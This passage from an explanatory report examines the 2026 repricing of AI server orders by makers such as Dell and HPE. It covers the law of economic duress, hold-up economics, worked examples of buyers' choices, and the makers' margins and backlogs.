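The owners lost because Mocatta concluded that they had later confirmed, or "affirmed", the higher price. A voidable agreement remains in force until the victim objects, and the victim can affirm it by words or conduct. The owners made their last payments without protest, accepted the ship and then waited eight months before acting, although the yard could no longer threaten to withhold it.

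#### Lawful and unlawful threats

The main modern authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel, a travel agent in Birmingham, sold almost nothing but the airline's tickets to Pakistan, and no other airline flew there directly from Britain. Travel agents were in dispute with the airline over unpaid commission. In September 2012 the airline gave notice that it would end Times Travel's contract, and three days later it cut the agent's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60. Times Travel would soon have gone out of business, so within a week it signed a new contract that gave up its claims to past commission, the largest of which a court later valued at £1.215 million.

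A party that claims economic duress must prove that the other side used an illegitimate threat or pressure, that the threat or pressure caused it to agree, and that it had no reasonable alternative. Times Travel clearly met the last two requirements. But the contract allowed the airline to cut the allocation and to end the agreement on a month's notice, so the airline had threatened to do only what it was entitled to do.

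All five judges ruled for the airline. They agreed that a lawful threat can amount to duress, but only rarely in negotiations between businesses. English law has no general duty to negotiate in good faith and no rule against using superior bargaining power. Lord Burrows would have allowed a claim if the airline had deliberately made the agent more vulnerable and then demanded that the agent give up claims the airline knew it had no defence to. The other four thought that would not be enough without more reprehensible conduct.

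A server buyer's claim therefore depends on the contract terms. If the maker promised a fixed price and threatens to keep the machines unless the buyer pays more, it is threatening to break the contract. Lord Burrows called that kind of threat the main example of economic duress in earlier cases. If the terms let the maker cancel at any time before shipment, the same threat is probably lawful, and the buyer's claim is very weak.

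A maker can also pressure a customer by threatening to withhold future business. In *CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher*, a case the Supreme Court discussed at length, a cigarette supplier wrongly billed a wholesaler for a stolen delivery and threatened to stop giving it credit. The wholesaler paid £17,000 and could not recover it by claiming duress, because the supplier was free to refuse credit and had honestly believed it was owed the money. A server maker that threatened to put a customer last in line for next year's GPUs might also be safe from a duress claim, unless it had already promised to supply them.

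Even without that difficulty, these claims are hard to win. In *DSND Subsea v Petroleum Geo-Services* (2000), an oil services company tried and failed to undo changes to the payment terms of a North Sea contract. The trade magazine *Building* cited the case as an example of how hard such deals are to reverse.

American law imposes a general duty of good faith on people performing a contract, which may help buyers. Lord Hodge, who wrote the majority judgment in the Times Travel case, expected American courts to be more open than English courts to claims about demands made in bad faith. But section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code may help sellers, because it lets the parties change a sales contract without new consideration. Under its official comment, a market shift that would make the seller lose money can be a legitimate reason to ask for a change, even if section 2-615 does not excuse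 the seller from performing. A buyer that agreed to pay more in 2026 might therefore find it hard to show that the server maker acted in bad faith.

### Three server buyers

In the illustrative examples below, three companies have each ordered servers for $2 million under contracts governed by English law. The contracts fix the price and give the maker no right to raise it or cancel, but shortly before delivery the maker demands $2.5 million from each company. Different contract terms or another country's law could change every result. An Irish judge, for example, may find English decisions persuasive but does not have to follow them.

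#### The buyer who pays silently

The first company signs a revised order, pays $2.5 million and receives its servers in March. In November its lawyers notice that the original price was fixed, and it asks for $500,000 back.

The company may have a good argument that the maker put illegitimate pressure on it in March, but its position is close to that of the *Atlantic Baron*'s owners. The maker will say that the company accepted the new price, used the servers for eight months and never complained. There is no fixed period after which a buyer loses its claim. A company still waiting for half its machines could say that the pressure had continued, because the maker might have withheld the rest. Once everything has arrived, the claim gets weaker with each month that the company doesn't complain.

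#### The buyer who pays under protest

Before paying, the second company writes to the maker that it owes only $2 million, is paying the rest because it can't get replacements in time, and will ask for that money back. It sues a few weeks after delivery.

In *The Cenk K*, an English case from 2012, a shipowner promised a vessel to a company that was selling scrap metal to buyers in China, then hired it out to someone else. The owner assured the company that it would provide another ship and pay for any loss. When time was running out, it offered the replacement only if the company gave up its claims. The company accepted under protest. Arbitrators later set aside the waiver, and the High Court upheld their decision.

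The arbitrators in that case relied not only on the protest but also on the shipowner's earlier breach and on the assurances that had stopped the company from looking for another ship. The server buyer would still have to prove that it had no reasonable alternative. Emails from other suppliers quoting delivery in nine months would be useful evidence. If another maker could have delivered similar machines the same week, the buyer could have bought those and sued for the difference in price.

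A letter of protest protects the company much less if the company signs a revised order that accepts the new price and gives up all claims. XTX's escrow arrangement with Dell avoided some of these problems.

#### The buyer who refuses and sues

The third company insists on the original price, and the maker refuses to deliver. The company buys similar servers elsewhere for $2.6 million and claims the extra $600,000, much as the Louisiana utility did with its tubing.

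A buyer that never agreed to pay more has the simplest legal case, because it doesn't need to prove duress. It only has to show that the price was fixed, that the maker failed to deliver, and how much that failure cost. The maker then has to prove that it had an excuse, and higher memory prices are unlikely to be enough.

But the company has to find another $2.6 million and may wait months for the replacements. A clause that limits the maker's liability could also reduce what the company recovers. If the company has misread its contract and the maker was entitled to charge $2.5 million, the company itself may have broken the agreement.

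A buyer could also ask a judge to order delivery. English courts usually award money for ordinary goods, because the buyer can use it to buy the same thing elsewhere, but they can make an exception in a shortage. In *Sky Petroleum v VIP Petroleum*, during the 1973 oil crisis, a judge temporarily barred a supplier from cutting off a petrol company because the company had little chance of finding petrol elsewhere. A server buyer could make a similar argument if no other maker could deliver in time. The argument would be weaker if comparable machines were available at a higher price, since money could then make up the difference.

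## Why trading firms and compute rental firms paid

Most of the affected buyers seem to have paid because refusing would have left them worse off. Unless a buyer could enforce the old price, its alternative was to buy replacement servers, which were about as expensive as the repriced ones and would have arrived months later. Trading firms could easily afford the increase, but it could turn a good investment into a loss for a compute rental firm that had already promised its customers a fixed rent.

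### How many buyers accepted

Apart from XTX, the press has named only three affected buyers: Jane Street, Optiver and Hudson River Trading. The three have not confirmed that they paid more, and they declined to comment or did not reply, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drasztikus áremelés az AI-szerverek piacán* (2026). Accounts of the Financial Times report differ on how many buyers accepted the higher prices. Faisal writes that firms "largely accepted" them. PC Format's *Producenci serwerów żądają nawet o 45% wyższych cen po wcześniejszym uzgodnieniu stawek* (2026) reports that customers mostly accept because they need the hardware for new data centres, while ICTjournal mentions only "some buyers". None gives a number. A buyer that quietly cancelled its order would probably not appear in these reports, so the share that paid may be lower than they suggest.

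The explanation that financial firms still pay because "the compute is valuable" comes from Ferreira's headline. ICTjournal and Faisal don't repeat the remark, and it is unclear who made it or whether that person spoke for more than one firm. It also explains only part of the decision, because a buyer that can enforce a fixed price gets the same machines at the old price. The servers were valuable to XTX too, and it went to court.

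### What the servers are worth to a trading firm

Jane Street, Optiver and Hudson River Trading trade with their own money and use computers to predict price movements. HardverFokusz.hu reports that they are building data centres for research and data processing. Large AI models are too slow for their fastest trades. Yaron Minsky of Jane Street says some of the firm's strategies must respond to a message in under 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), according to Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*. A large language model might take a million times as long. Marc Khoury of Hudson River Trading says such models are good at predicting prices a minute ahead, but "not fast enough to monetize it". Blockworks therefore expects Jane Street to use its new computing power for trades it holds for at least a minute or two.

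A late delivery would slow a trading firm's research, though the firm could still trade. Researchers train models on past market data and discard the ones that don't work, so with fewer GPUs they can test fewer ideas. If a competitor finds a pattern first and trades on it, little profit may be left in it six months later.

Trading firms spend a lot on computing, and they can afford to. In April 2026 Jane Street signed a $6 billion agreement to use CoreWeave's servers and bought a $1 billion stake in the company, according to The Next Web (2026), which puts Jane Street's annual net trading revenue at $20.5 billion. Hudson River Trading had record trading revenue of $11.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *Hudson River Trading第二季度交易收入达到创纪录的114亿美元* (2026). That is about $180 million per trading day, so a $30 million increase on a $100 million server order would equal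 about a sixth of one day's revenue.

Suppose Hudson River Trading received that demand, and another maker offered the same servers six months later at the old price of $100 million. At its second-quarter pace, the firm would take in $22.8 billion during the wait. Ignoring running costs, the extra $30 million would be worth paying if having the servers from the start raised that revenue by at least 0.13%. Outsiders can't tell whether one cluster has that much effect, but a firm that believed it did would pay the higher price despite the much cheaper offer. In late 2026, it probably couldn't have found such an offer.

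### How a committed buyer loses bargaining power

Economists call this kind of problem a hold-up. One party makes an investment that is worth much less outside the deal, and the other then uses this to demand better terms. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the classic account in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their main example, a publisher pays the owner of a printing press $5,500 a day, while the next best customer would pay $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher can demand a price cut of almost $2,000 a day, and the owner still does better by accepting than by switching customers.

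In the server market, the buyer is the side that has committed itself. Before it orders, it can choose between several makers. By the time the servers are nearly ready, it may have put up a building, reserved electricity and hired staff. It has also spent months in the maker's queue, and it can't transfer that time to another maker. Oliver Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), called this change from many possible partners to one the "fundamental transformation".

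The maker is much less committed, because it can sell most GPU servers to someone else if the customer cancels, and in a shortage it may get a higher price. In a glut, the buyer would have the advantage and could threaten to refuse delivery unless the maker cut the price.

#### A $100 million order

Suppose a trading firm has ordered servers for $100 million, and the maker asks for $130 million just before delivery. Prices have risen everywhere, so another maker would also charge $130 million and would take six months to deliver. Switching would save the firm nothing and delay its servers by six months, so it should pay unless it can enforce the old price.

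In general, a firm should pay the new price if it is lower than the price elsewhere plus the cost of waiting. If another maker charged $130 million and a six-month delay would cost the firm $14 million, it should pay up to $144 million. If the other maker charged $110 million instead, the limit would be $124 million, and the firm should refuse to pay $130 million.

Only part of the price increase is a hold-up in the strict sense. In the original example, the first $30 million is the rise in the market price, which any new customer would have to pay. The maker could charge up to $14 million more only because the firm has already waited and would have to start again. So a firm can pay 30% more than it expected without paying more than the market price. Its complaint then depends on whether the maker promised to protect it from rises in the market price.

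#### The cost of waiting

Renting GPUs until the replacements arrived was a poor alternative in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes customers competing to pay $14 an hour for each Nvidia B200 GPU on Amazon's spot market, where prices move with demand. Some large rental firms had stopped renting out single servers, and customers were searching for as few as 64 GPUs.

At the price XTX agreed with Dell, about $327,000 per server, $100 million buys about 306 servers. If each has eight GPUs, renting that many GPUs for six months at the spot price of $14 an hour would cost about $150 million, more than buying the servers. A large customer with a longer contract would pay much less, but even at a hypothetical $3 an hour, renting would cost $32 million, slightly more than the price increase XTX was trying to avoid.

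AI companies also value time highly. Vaughan reports in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* that Anthropic was pressing its partners to speed up data centres covered by $530 billion of leasing deals, because each server it connected sooner could be extremely profitable. Such a buyer loses more from a six-month delay than from a moderate price increase. It also competes with trading firms for the same machines, so a server maker can easily find another customer.

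#### What an enforceable fixed price changes

If the maker had clearly promised a price of $100 million, the firm could buy elsewhere for $130 million and claim the $30 million difference from the maker. The maker would then gain little by refusing to deliver, and might also owe compensation for the delay. The firm may never need to sue, because a maker that expects to lose in court has a reason to deliver at the old price.

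A doubtful contract protects the buyer much less. If the firm thinks it has an even chance of winning, its claim is worth about $15 million before legal costs, and walking away still means a six-month wait. The firm will usually do better to pay, preferably under protest so that it can try to recover the money later. XTX could take a firmer position partly because it had paid for price certainty and could leave the disputed amount in escrow. Most of the other buyers may have had only an indicative price, in which case they gave up no rights by paying.

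### Why the makers' reputation did not protect buyers

A server maker that treats a customer badly may lose that customer's next order. Klein, Crawford and Alchian considered this objection and argued that a seller may keep even a promise no court would enforce, if it would lose more in future business than it would gain by breaking the promise.

Suppose the maker normally earns $8 million on a $100 million order. If it demands an extra $30 million, it would have to lose almost four later orders of the same size to be worse off. A trading firm that plans several more data centres could credibly threaten to withhold that many. But during a shortage, a lost order costs the maker much less than $8 million, because another customer will take the machines. Yang Yuanqing, Lenovo's chief executive, told 刘 that supply, not demand, was now the main limit on its AI server business. Lenovo counted more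 than 530 billion yuan of potential orders for AI infrastructure, though not all of them will become sales.

An angry customer also has few other suppliers to turn to. The Financial Times reported similar demands by all four makers, so a firm that leaves Dell for HPE may face the same demand there. If buyers think every maker raises prices after signing, a single maker does little damage to its reputation by doing so.

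Dell's orders show no sign of a boycott so far. The company took in $60.9 billion of AI server orders in its second fiscal quarter and ended the quarter with a backlog of $95 billion. In the third quarter it sold $22.0 billion of AI servers, yet the backlog rose to $132.3 billion, which implies about $59 billion of new orders. The Irish press had covered the XTX lawsuit before the third quarter began. But these figures are weak evidence about trading firms, which account for only a small part of Dell's sales, and higher prices on existing orders could have added to the backlog.

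HPE's experience suggests that reputation matters more with smaller customers. According to 刘, Simon Ewington, who runs HPE's reseller business worldwide, said the company stopped repricing orders below $1 million to give customers and resellers more certainty about prices. HPE's risk had also fallen by then, so it is hard to tell how much resellers' complaints contributed to the decision.

Customers may also retaliate once memory is plentiful, when a trading firm can choose freely between makers and may prefer one that kept its word in 2026. But if the shortage lasts until 2028, the maker won't lose that business for at least a year, and it gets the extra $30 million now.

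### Rental firms with a fixed rent

A compute rental firm may have promised its customers a price before it knew what its servers would cost. Suppose it agrees to buy servers for $100 million, borrowing $70 million and putting in $30 million itself. After electricity, staff and other running costs, the servers would earn $28 million a year for five years, or $140 million. Then the server maker raises the price by 25%.

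| | Original price | After a 25% increase |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $100 million | $125 million |
| Income over five years, after running costs | $140 million | $140 million |
| Surplus before interest | $40 million | $15 million |
| Loan | $70 million | $70 million |
| Owner's own contribution | $30 million | $55 million |
| Interest, at 8% a year | $17.7 million | $17.7 million |
| Surplus after interest | $22.3 million | −$2.7 million |

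The interest figure is for a loan repaid in equal yearly instalments. At the original price, the owner earns a return of about 22% a year on its $30 million. After the increase, it puts in $55 million and gets slightly less than that back over five years. The 25% rise in server prices therefore removes the whole profit, and the owner also has to find another $25 million at short notice.

CoreWeave and Nscale borrow against signed customer contracts to buy hardware, according to Faisal. A lender that relies on the rent for repayment has no reason to lend more when the servers cost more and the rent has not changed. It may even lend less, because the project is now riskier.

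Paying can still be the better choice. If the firm cancels, it may owe its customer compensation and have to keep paying for a building and electricity it can't use. In the example, it should pay if cancelling would cost more than $2.7 million. The firm may also expect the servers to earn money for longer than five years. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing contracts for Nvidia's older H100 GPUs at the same rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, some for another four years. A sixth year at $28 million would more than cover the $25 million increase.

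#### IREN's order from Dell

A purchase by IREN, an American-listed data centre operator that used to mine cryptocurrency, shows the real amounts involved. In May 2026 it agreed to buy Nvidia Blackwell systems from Dell for about $1.6 billion, Mistry and Babu report. The price covers GPUs, servers, storage, networking, installation and warranties. IREN needs the systems for a five-year cloud contract worth $3.4 billion, and expects them to be ready by early 2027.

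If running costs took a third of the contract revenue, IREN would have about $2.27 billion left, or 1.4 times the price of the equipment, the same ratio as in the example above. A 25% price increase would then cost IREN another $400 million and cut its surplus before interest from about $670 million to $270 million. There are no reports that Dell has asked IREN for more money. The announcement gives a purchase price but doesn't state whether Dell may change it before delivery.

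IREN also pays after delivery, which gives it some protection. If a maker demanded more before shipping and IREN refused, the maker would have received no money and would need another buyer for $1.6 billion of equipment, though in a shortage it could probably find one. IREN could look for another supplier without first having to recover a payment. But its co-chief executive, Daniel Roberts, said that in this market "time-to-compute is everything", which suggests that IREN would be reluctant to cancel.

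Nscale, a British rental firm, plans to install more than 300,000 Nvidia GPUs over two years, according to ABI Research's *AI Server Prices Are Set to Rise*. If every eight GPUs cost as much as one of XTX's servers, the total would be about $12.3 billion, and a 10% price increase would add $1.2 billion. Repricing would affect only the orders Nscale had already placed. It can still adjust the rent on the other GPUs if it hasn't yet signed customers for them.

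#### Rental firms that can raise the rent

A rental firm can profit from the same shortage if its servers are not yet under contract. Liu reports in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* that many cloud providers have raised prices for AI developers because of the cost of Nvidia servers. Amazon Web Services had raised its GPU prices by 20% by August 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

To recover a $25 million increase over five years, the rental firm in the example needs another $5 million a year. If it charges $40 million a year, it has to raise the rent by 12.5%. A 20% rise, like Amazon's, would bring in another $8 million a year. A higher server price can therefore ruin the firm if it signed up its customers before the increase, but hardly matter if it signed them up afterwards.

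Some rental firms with weaker profits delayed or stopped new clusters, Digital Today reports, which left fewer GPUs for rent while demand was rising. A firm that had not promised capacity to anyone could wait without breaking a contract. These decisions are consistent with the reports that most buyers paid, because those reports are about buyers that had already ordered the machines and needed them.

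A trading firm that rents may also be able to pass the risk of a price increase to the rental firm. If Jane Street's agreement with CoreWeave fixes the rent, a higher server price reduces CoreWeave's profit and leaves Jane Street's bill unchanged, though Jane Street would bear some of the loss through its stake in CoreWeave. The new systems in the agreement include Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the generation affected by the August 2026 price notice, which came four months after the two companies signed.

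Publicly funded projects have a problem similar to that of rental firms that charge a fixed rent. The EU has committed about €20 billion to AI "gigafactories", and a French consortium has bid $10 billion to build one of them, according to The Next Web. Both based their budgets on the previous year's hardware prices. If servers made up 60% of the French project's cost, a 15% increase in server prices would add $900 million, and the consortium would have to ask for more money or buy fewer machines.

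### Paying in advance

Lenovo's finance chief, Zheng Xiaoming, told 刘 that some customers have gone beyond accepting a higher price and offered to pay in full in advance. This is the best evidence from a named executive that buyers feared not getting machines at all. But Lenovo benefits from early payment, and Zheng was speaking only about "some" customers.

Early payment is fairly cheap for a buyer that has the cash. A trading firm that pays $100 million six months before delivery, when it could have earned 5% a year on the money, gives up $2.5 million, much less than the likely cost of a six-month delay. A rental firm that borrows $70 million of the price at 8% would pay $2.8 million in interest over the same period, before it collected any rent.

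The larger risk is that prepayment makes a hold-up easier. A buyer that pays on delivery can refuse a higher price and keep its money. If a buyer has already paid $100 million and the maker asks for another $30 million, the buyer must get the $100 million back before it can buy from someone else. Meanwhile, the maker has both the servers and the money. If the maker became insolvent, the buyer could lose much of its payment.

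Prepayment can also help the buyer if the maker uses the money to buy memory early. But a careful buyer would prepay only in return for a fixed price or a guaranteed place in the queue, since otherwise it is giving the maker a cheap loan.

Lenovo gives credit to large internet companies, which have the most cash, but requires some newer cloud companies to prepay. In some projects, a financial institution lends the cloud company the money to pay Lenovo. This protects Lenovo if the cloud company fails, but the cloud company starts owing interest and would have to go back to the lender if Lenovo later raised the price.

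### What the largest cloud companies can do instead

Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, also faced unexpected price increases, according to PC Format's account of the Financial Times report. Fortune (2026) reported that the August notice of higher prices for 2027 also went to large data centre operators. But hyperscalers can deal directly with the memory manufacturers, which gives them an advantage over trading firms.

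Some hyperscalers agreed to pay up to 50% more for DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2025, well before the demands of November 2026, according to TechSpot's *DRAM prices soar as hyperscalers pay 50% more for only partial orders* (2025). The American companies placed open-ended orders with Micron, while Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to lobby Samsung and SK Hynix for a share of the supply, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. A trading firm that needs a few hundred servers buys far too little memory to get that kind of attention from memory makers.

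If a cloud company buys memory directly and supplies it to the assembler, the assembler can't use the price of that memory as a reason to charge more just before delivery. The memory manufacturer can still raise its price, though a long-term agreement can limit the increases. Memory bought directly is still expensive, and even the hyperscalers received only part of what they ordered.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian expected companies that fear a hold-up to take control of more of their supply chain. Their best-known case was General Motors, which bought its supplier of car bodies, Fisher Body, in 1926 after years of friction over a long-term contract. Ronald Coase later disputed that Fisher had held General Motors up. Hyperscalers can order from contract manufacturers, arrange some of the parts themselves and spread the cost over many customers, so they have not needed to buy a server maker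 or a memory factory. A trading firm can't do much of that for a single data centre, so it depends far more on the wording of its contract with the server maker.

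## Whether the increases cover costs or add profit

Server makers had reason to raise prices in 2026 because memory cost them several times as much as a year earlier. They could also have used the shortage to earn more on each machine, since their customers had few other suppliers. Their accounts can help distinguish cost recovery from extra profit, but only for a company as a whole. Dell's infrastructure division, which sells servers and storage, made four times as much operating profit in the quarter ending 30 October 2026 as a year earlier.

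### Gross margin when costs rise

Gross profit is the selling price minus the cost of making the product, which for a server is mostly the cost of components. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of the price. Operating profit is what remains of gross profit after the company pays overheads, such as research and sales staff.

Suppose a server costs $90 to make and sells for $100, a gross margin of 10%. Higher memory prices then raise the cost by $20, to $110.

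| New price | Gross profit | Gross margin | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$10 | −10% | The maker bears the whole increase |
| $120 | $10 | 8.3% | The customer pays exactly the added cost |
| $122.22 | $12.22 | 10% | The maker keeps its percentage margin |
| $130 | $20 | 15.4% | The maker doubles its profit on the server |

At $122.22 the maker earns $2.22 more per server than before, but part of that covers real costs. If it pays for the memory three months before the customer pays for the server, borrowing the extra $20 at 8% a year costs $0.40. Replacing a failed module under warranty also costs more. These costs would be far too small to explain a price of $130.

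A company that only recovers its costs should have a falling gross margin, and one that exploits the shortage should have a rising one. This test works only if the company keeps selling the same mix of products. Total revenue and gross profit also don't show whether it sold more servers or charged more for each one. If it sells twice as many servers at the old price and cost, both totals double and its margin stays the same. The same happens if it sells the same number of servers at twice the price and cost.

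### Dell's accounts

Dell published its results two days after the Financial Times report. The table combines figures from Dell (2026), CBINEWS's *戴尔科技集团公布 2027 财年第三财季财报* (2026) and Burke's *Dell AI Backlog Hits $132.3B* (2026). Each product's year-earlier sales are estimated from the growth rates Dell gave.

| Dell, quarter to the end of October | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $27.0 billion | $54.9 billion |
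| AI servers | about $5.6 billion | $22.0 billion |
| Traditional servers and networking | about $4.5 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Storage | about $4.0 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Operating profit, whole company | $2.1 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Operating profit, infrastructure division | $1.74 billion | $7.12 billion |
| The same as a share of the division's revenue | 12.3% | 17.0% |

Dell's operating expenses were $4.117 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *戴尔Q3营收549亿美元同比增103%，AI服务器收入220亿美元* (2026). Adding them to operating profit gives a gross profit of about $11.6 billion, or 21.0% of revenue, compared with 20.7% a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St. Dell's revenue doubled while its gross margin barely changed, so its gross profit also roughly doubled.

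Dell's operating profit grew much faster because operating expenses rose by only 19% while revenue doubled, so they fell from about 12.8% of revenue to 7.5%. That accounts for nearly all of the rise in operating margin, from 7.8% to 13.5%. *Dell and HP beat expectations, but their fortunes are diverging* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the analyst Dave Vellante, who also attributed the jump in profit to this effect and added that the backlog lets Dell be selective about its orders. Giving scarce parts to the customers who pay best can raise a company's profits without any repricing.

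Dell's executives have said openly that the company passes higher costs on to customers. Michael Dell told investors in September, "Yes, costs are going up. Yes, we price all that through" (Burke, 2026, *Dell CEO Michael Dell*). He also said that the company tends to do better than its competitors when supply is tight. Singh wrote in the Reuters article *Dell again lifts annual forecasts as AI demand powers record results* that Dell had protected its margins from the shortage by raising prices. If "margins" means percentages, Dell's pricing matches the $122.22 price in the example, where the customer pays the extra cost and a little more.

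The comparison with 2025 is fairly clean because Dell's own costs had not yet started to rise. On its investor call on 25 November 2025, Dell (2025) described the quarter as "deflationary" for components and was confident it could "adjust pricing as needed". XTX paid for price certainty that month.

### AI servers and traditional servers

AI servers earn Dell much less per dollar of sales than its other infrastructure products. Statementdog's *戴爾 (DELL) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of the November 2025 call, puts their gross margin in the mid-single digits. The executives may have meant operating margin, in which case the gross margin was somewhat higher. At a fixed price, a maker that earns $5 on a $100 server loses money once its costs rise by more than about 5%. This is the best argument that the price increases cover costs.

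Dell doesn't publish a separate profit for AI servers, but the division's total profit allows a rough estimate. Suppose AI servers had an operating margin of 5% in both years. In 2025 they would have earned about $0.3 billion, leaving $1.5 billion from traditional servers, networking and storage, or 17% of those products' sales. In 2026 they would have earned $1.1 billion, leaving $6.0 billion from the other products, or 30% of their sales. If the margin on the other products had instead stayed at 17%, the margin on AI servers would have had to rise from 5% to about 17% to produce the same total. So at least one part of the division became much more profitable.

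Most of this rise in operating margin could still come from spreading overheads over more sales. If overheads were 20% of sales of the other products in 2025 and those sales then more than doubled, overheads might have fallen to 10% of sales, which would have raised operating margin by 10 points with no change in pricing. The remaining three points could come from higher prices or from better products.

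The average price of Dell's traditional servers would have risen even if memory had stayed cheap, because the mix of machines it sold had changed. Dell's chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, said that CPU servers for running AI models were the fastest-growing kind and sold for about twice as much as an ordinary business server, according to 杨 (2026), in *戴尔：AI服务器积压订单突破1320亿美元*. Customers were also replacing many old machines with a few large ones. 鲍, in *戴尔电话会：“缺的就是DRAM、DRAM、DRAM！*, reports that one server of Dell's newest generation can do the work of 12 to 14 old ones.

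Higher prices alone are unlikely to explain Dell's growth in traditional servers and networking, where revenue rose to 3.35 times the year-earlier level. IDC's average price for a server without a GPU had risen by a third by June. If Dell's prices had risen at that rate, it would have needed to sell 2.5 times as many machines to reach that revenue. Its prices probably rose more than that, but some of the growth must have come from selling more machines. Even so, Barclays attributed a considerable part of Dell's forecast growth for the year to rising memory prices, according to 金融界's *戴尔CEO迈克尔·戴尔称，内存短缺远未结束，约950亿美元AI服务器订单交付受限* (2026).

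Dell's PC business is a useful comparison because it faced the same memory shortage without the same demand. Its revenue rose by 3%, but its operating profit fell by 6% to $704 million, and its operating margin fell from about 6.0% to 5.5%. Sales to consumers, who can easily keep an old laptop for another year, fell by 15%. Expensive memory alone evidently did not make Dell more profitable. Dell earned more where customers badly wanted machines and had few alternatives, although that demand also let it sell more machines.

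### HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro

HPE's profits also rose sharply. In the quarter to October 2026, its revenue grew by 50% to $14.5 billion, and its server revenue grew by 95%, from about $4.5 billion to $8.8 billion, according to *HPE Posts Its Fastest Revenue Growth on Record* (Faisal, 2026). Net income, the profit after interest and tax, rose from $175 million to $1.82 billion, or from 1.8% of revenue to about 12.6%. But net income includes one-off gains and charges, and HPE earns some of it from networking, so the tenfold rise doesn't measure the change in profit per server.

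The $8.8 billion covers servers of all kinds, although Faisal's headline describes the growth as a near-doubling of AI server sales. HPE took only $2.4 billion in new AI orders in the previous quarter and ended it with an AI backlog of $6.8 billion, 刘 reports. That backlog was about a fourteenth of Dell's at the time. Much of HPE's server revenue therefore probably came from traditional machines, where memory and flash make up over half the material cost. HPE expected memory to stay expensive into 2027. LeMagIT's *Résultats financiers* (2026) attributes the record sales partly to a better supply of GPUs, which would have let HPE deliver more machines.

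This was also the first quarter after HPE restored price protection for orders below $1 million. HPE made a large profit while bearing the risk that costs would rise on those orders, although many of the machines it shipped would have been ordered before the protection took effect.

Lenovo's finance chief, Zheng Xiaoming, talked mainly about cash. He told Liu that Lenovo had to spend more to stock parts in advance because storage products had become so expensive, while some newer cloud providers took a long time to pay. Gross margin leaves out the cost of financing that stock. Lenovo's 530 billion yuan of potential AI orders can't be compared directly with Dell's backlog, because Lenovo hasn't yet accepted all of them.

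Supermicro's August forecast strengthened investors' confidence in AI demand, according to Singh. But demand could be high whether the price increases only cover costs or also add profit. Dell's margins are also a poor guide to Supermicro's, because Supermicro has no large PC or storage business to support it.

### Memory bought before prices rose

A server maker that holds memory while its price rises can temporarily earn extra profit. Suppose it bought the memory for a server for $20, the same memory now costs $40, and the other parts cost $70. If it sets its price from today's costs to earn a 10% margin, it charges $122.22. Its accounts record the $20 it paid for the memory, so the server's cost is $90 and the gross profit is $32.22, a margin of 26%. Once the old stock runs out, the cost rises to $110 and the margin returns to 10%. If memory prices fall, the maker is left with expensive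 modules while competitors can buy cheaper ones.

Dell's inventories rose from $10.4 billion to $29.4 billion in a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Dell Technologies Q3 2027* (2026). At the rate Dell was selling, that would last about 62 days, up from 44 a year earlier. The total includes GPUs and finished machines as well as memory, so it is uncertain how much Dell could have gained from holding memory it bought before prices rose. If $10 billion of the inventory had been memory and prices had risen by 15% before Dell used it, the gain could have been $1.5 billion, a fifth of Dell's operating profit for the quarter.

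金融界 reports that Dell buys DRAM close to final assembly and relies on long-term agreements for supply. Dell therefore keeps less money in stock, and may well have gained less from memory bought before prices rose than it would have with a larger stock. The policy also leaves it more exposed to rising memory costs on fixed-price orders.

Financing an extra $19 billion of stock at 6% a year would also cost Dell $285 million a quarter, though suppliers that give Dell time to pay bear some of this. That is small compared with the $5.3 billion increase in quarterly operating profit. Dell's operations brought in $4.5 billion of cash during the quarter, less than its net income of $5.7 billion.

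Dell's forecast for the next quarter is consistent with some of the profit being temporary. Dell expected revenue to rise slightly, to $56.3 billion, but adjusted earnings per share to fall from $9.45 to $8.40. Selling a larger share of low-margin AI servers would also lower earnings on similar revenue. Dell may also have been cautious, since its revenue in the October quarter was almost $6 billion above its forecast.

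### How much Dell could have absorbed

Dell could easily have afforded to lose money on the XTX order, but it may have been concerned about its other orders too. It returned $4.9 billion to shareholders in the quarter, 70 times the most it demanded from XTX ($70 million), and its board approved another $25 billion of share purchases. But a cost increase of 12% of the price, roughly what Dell demanded from XTX, would add $16 billion across its $132.3 billion backlog. That is nearly all the operating profit Dell made in the first nine months of its financial year.

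But most of the backlog was much newer than XTX's order. Dell booked $60.9 billion of AI orders in the quarter to July and $60.2 billion in the quarter to October. If it ships the oldest orders first, more than 90% of the backlog dates from May 2026 or later, after the steepest increases in DRAM prices. If memory was a tenth of the cost of those machines, TrendForce's rates to the end of 2026 would add about $2 billion to $4 billion to the cost of the whole backlog. At a 5% margin, Dell would earn $6.6 billion on it. So conventional memory alone would not turn the backlog into a loss, although a large price increase from Nvidia could.

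There is also no sign that repricing added much to Dell's backlog outside the reported orders. The change in the backlog implies about $59 billion of new orders, slightly less than the $60.2 billion Dell reported. This calculation would miss price increases if Dell counts the extra amount on a repriced order as a new order.

### Where most of the extra money went

Even a server maker that protects its percentage margin pays most of a price increase to its suppliers. In the example, the customer pays $22.22 more, of which $20 goes to the memory manufacturer and $2.22 to the server maker. At Dell's overall gross margin of 21%, suppliers would get 79% of the increase, and at a 5% margin they would get 95%.

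A price increase is almost all profit for memory manufacturers, because the chips cost about as much to make as before. DRAM revenue grew by about $38 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, to more than $192.6 billion, according to TrendForce's figures. If all DRAM prices rose by the 13–18% that TrendForce estimated for conventional DRAM, $20 billion to $28 billion of that growth came from higher prices. By comparison, Dell's quarterly operating profit rose by $5.3 billion over a whole year. Part of the DRAM increase came from phone and PC makers rather than server buyers.

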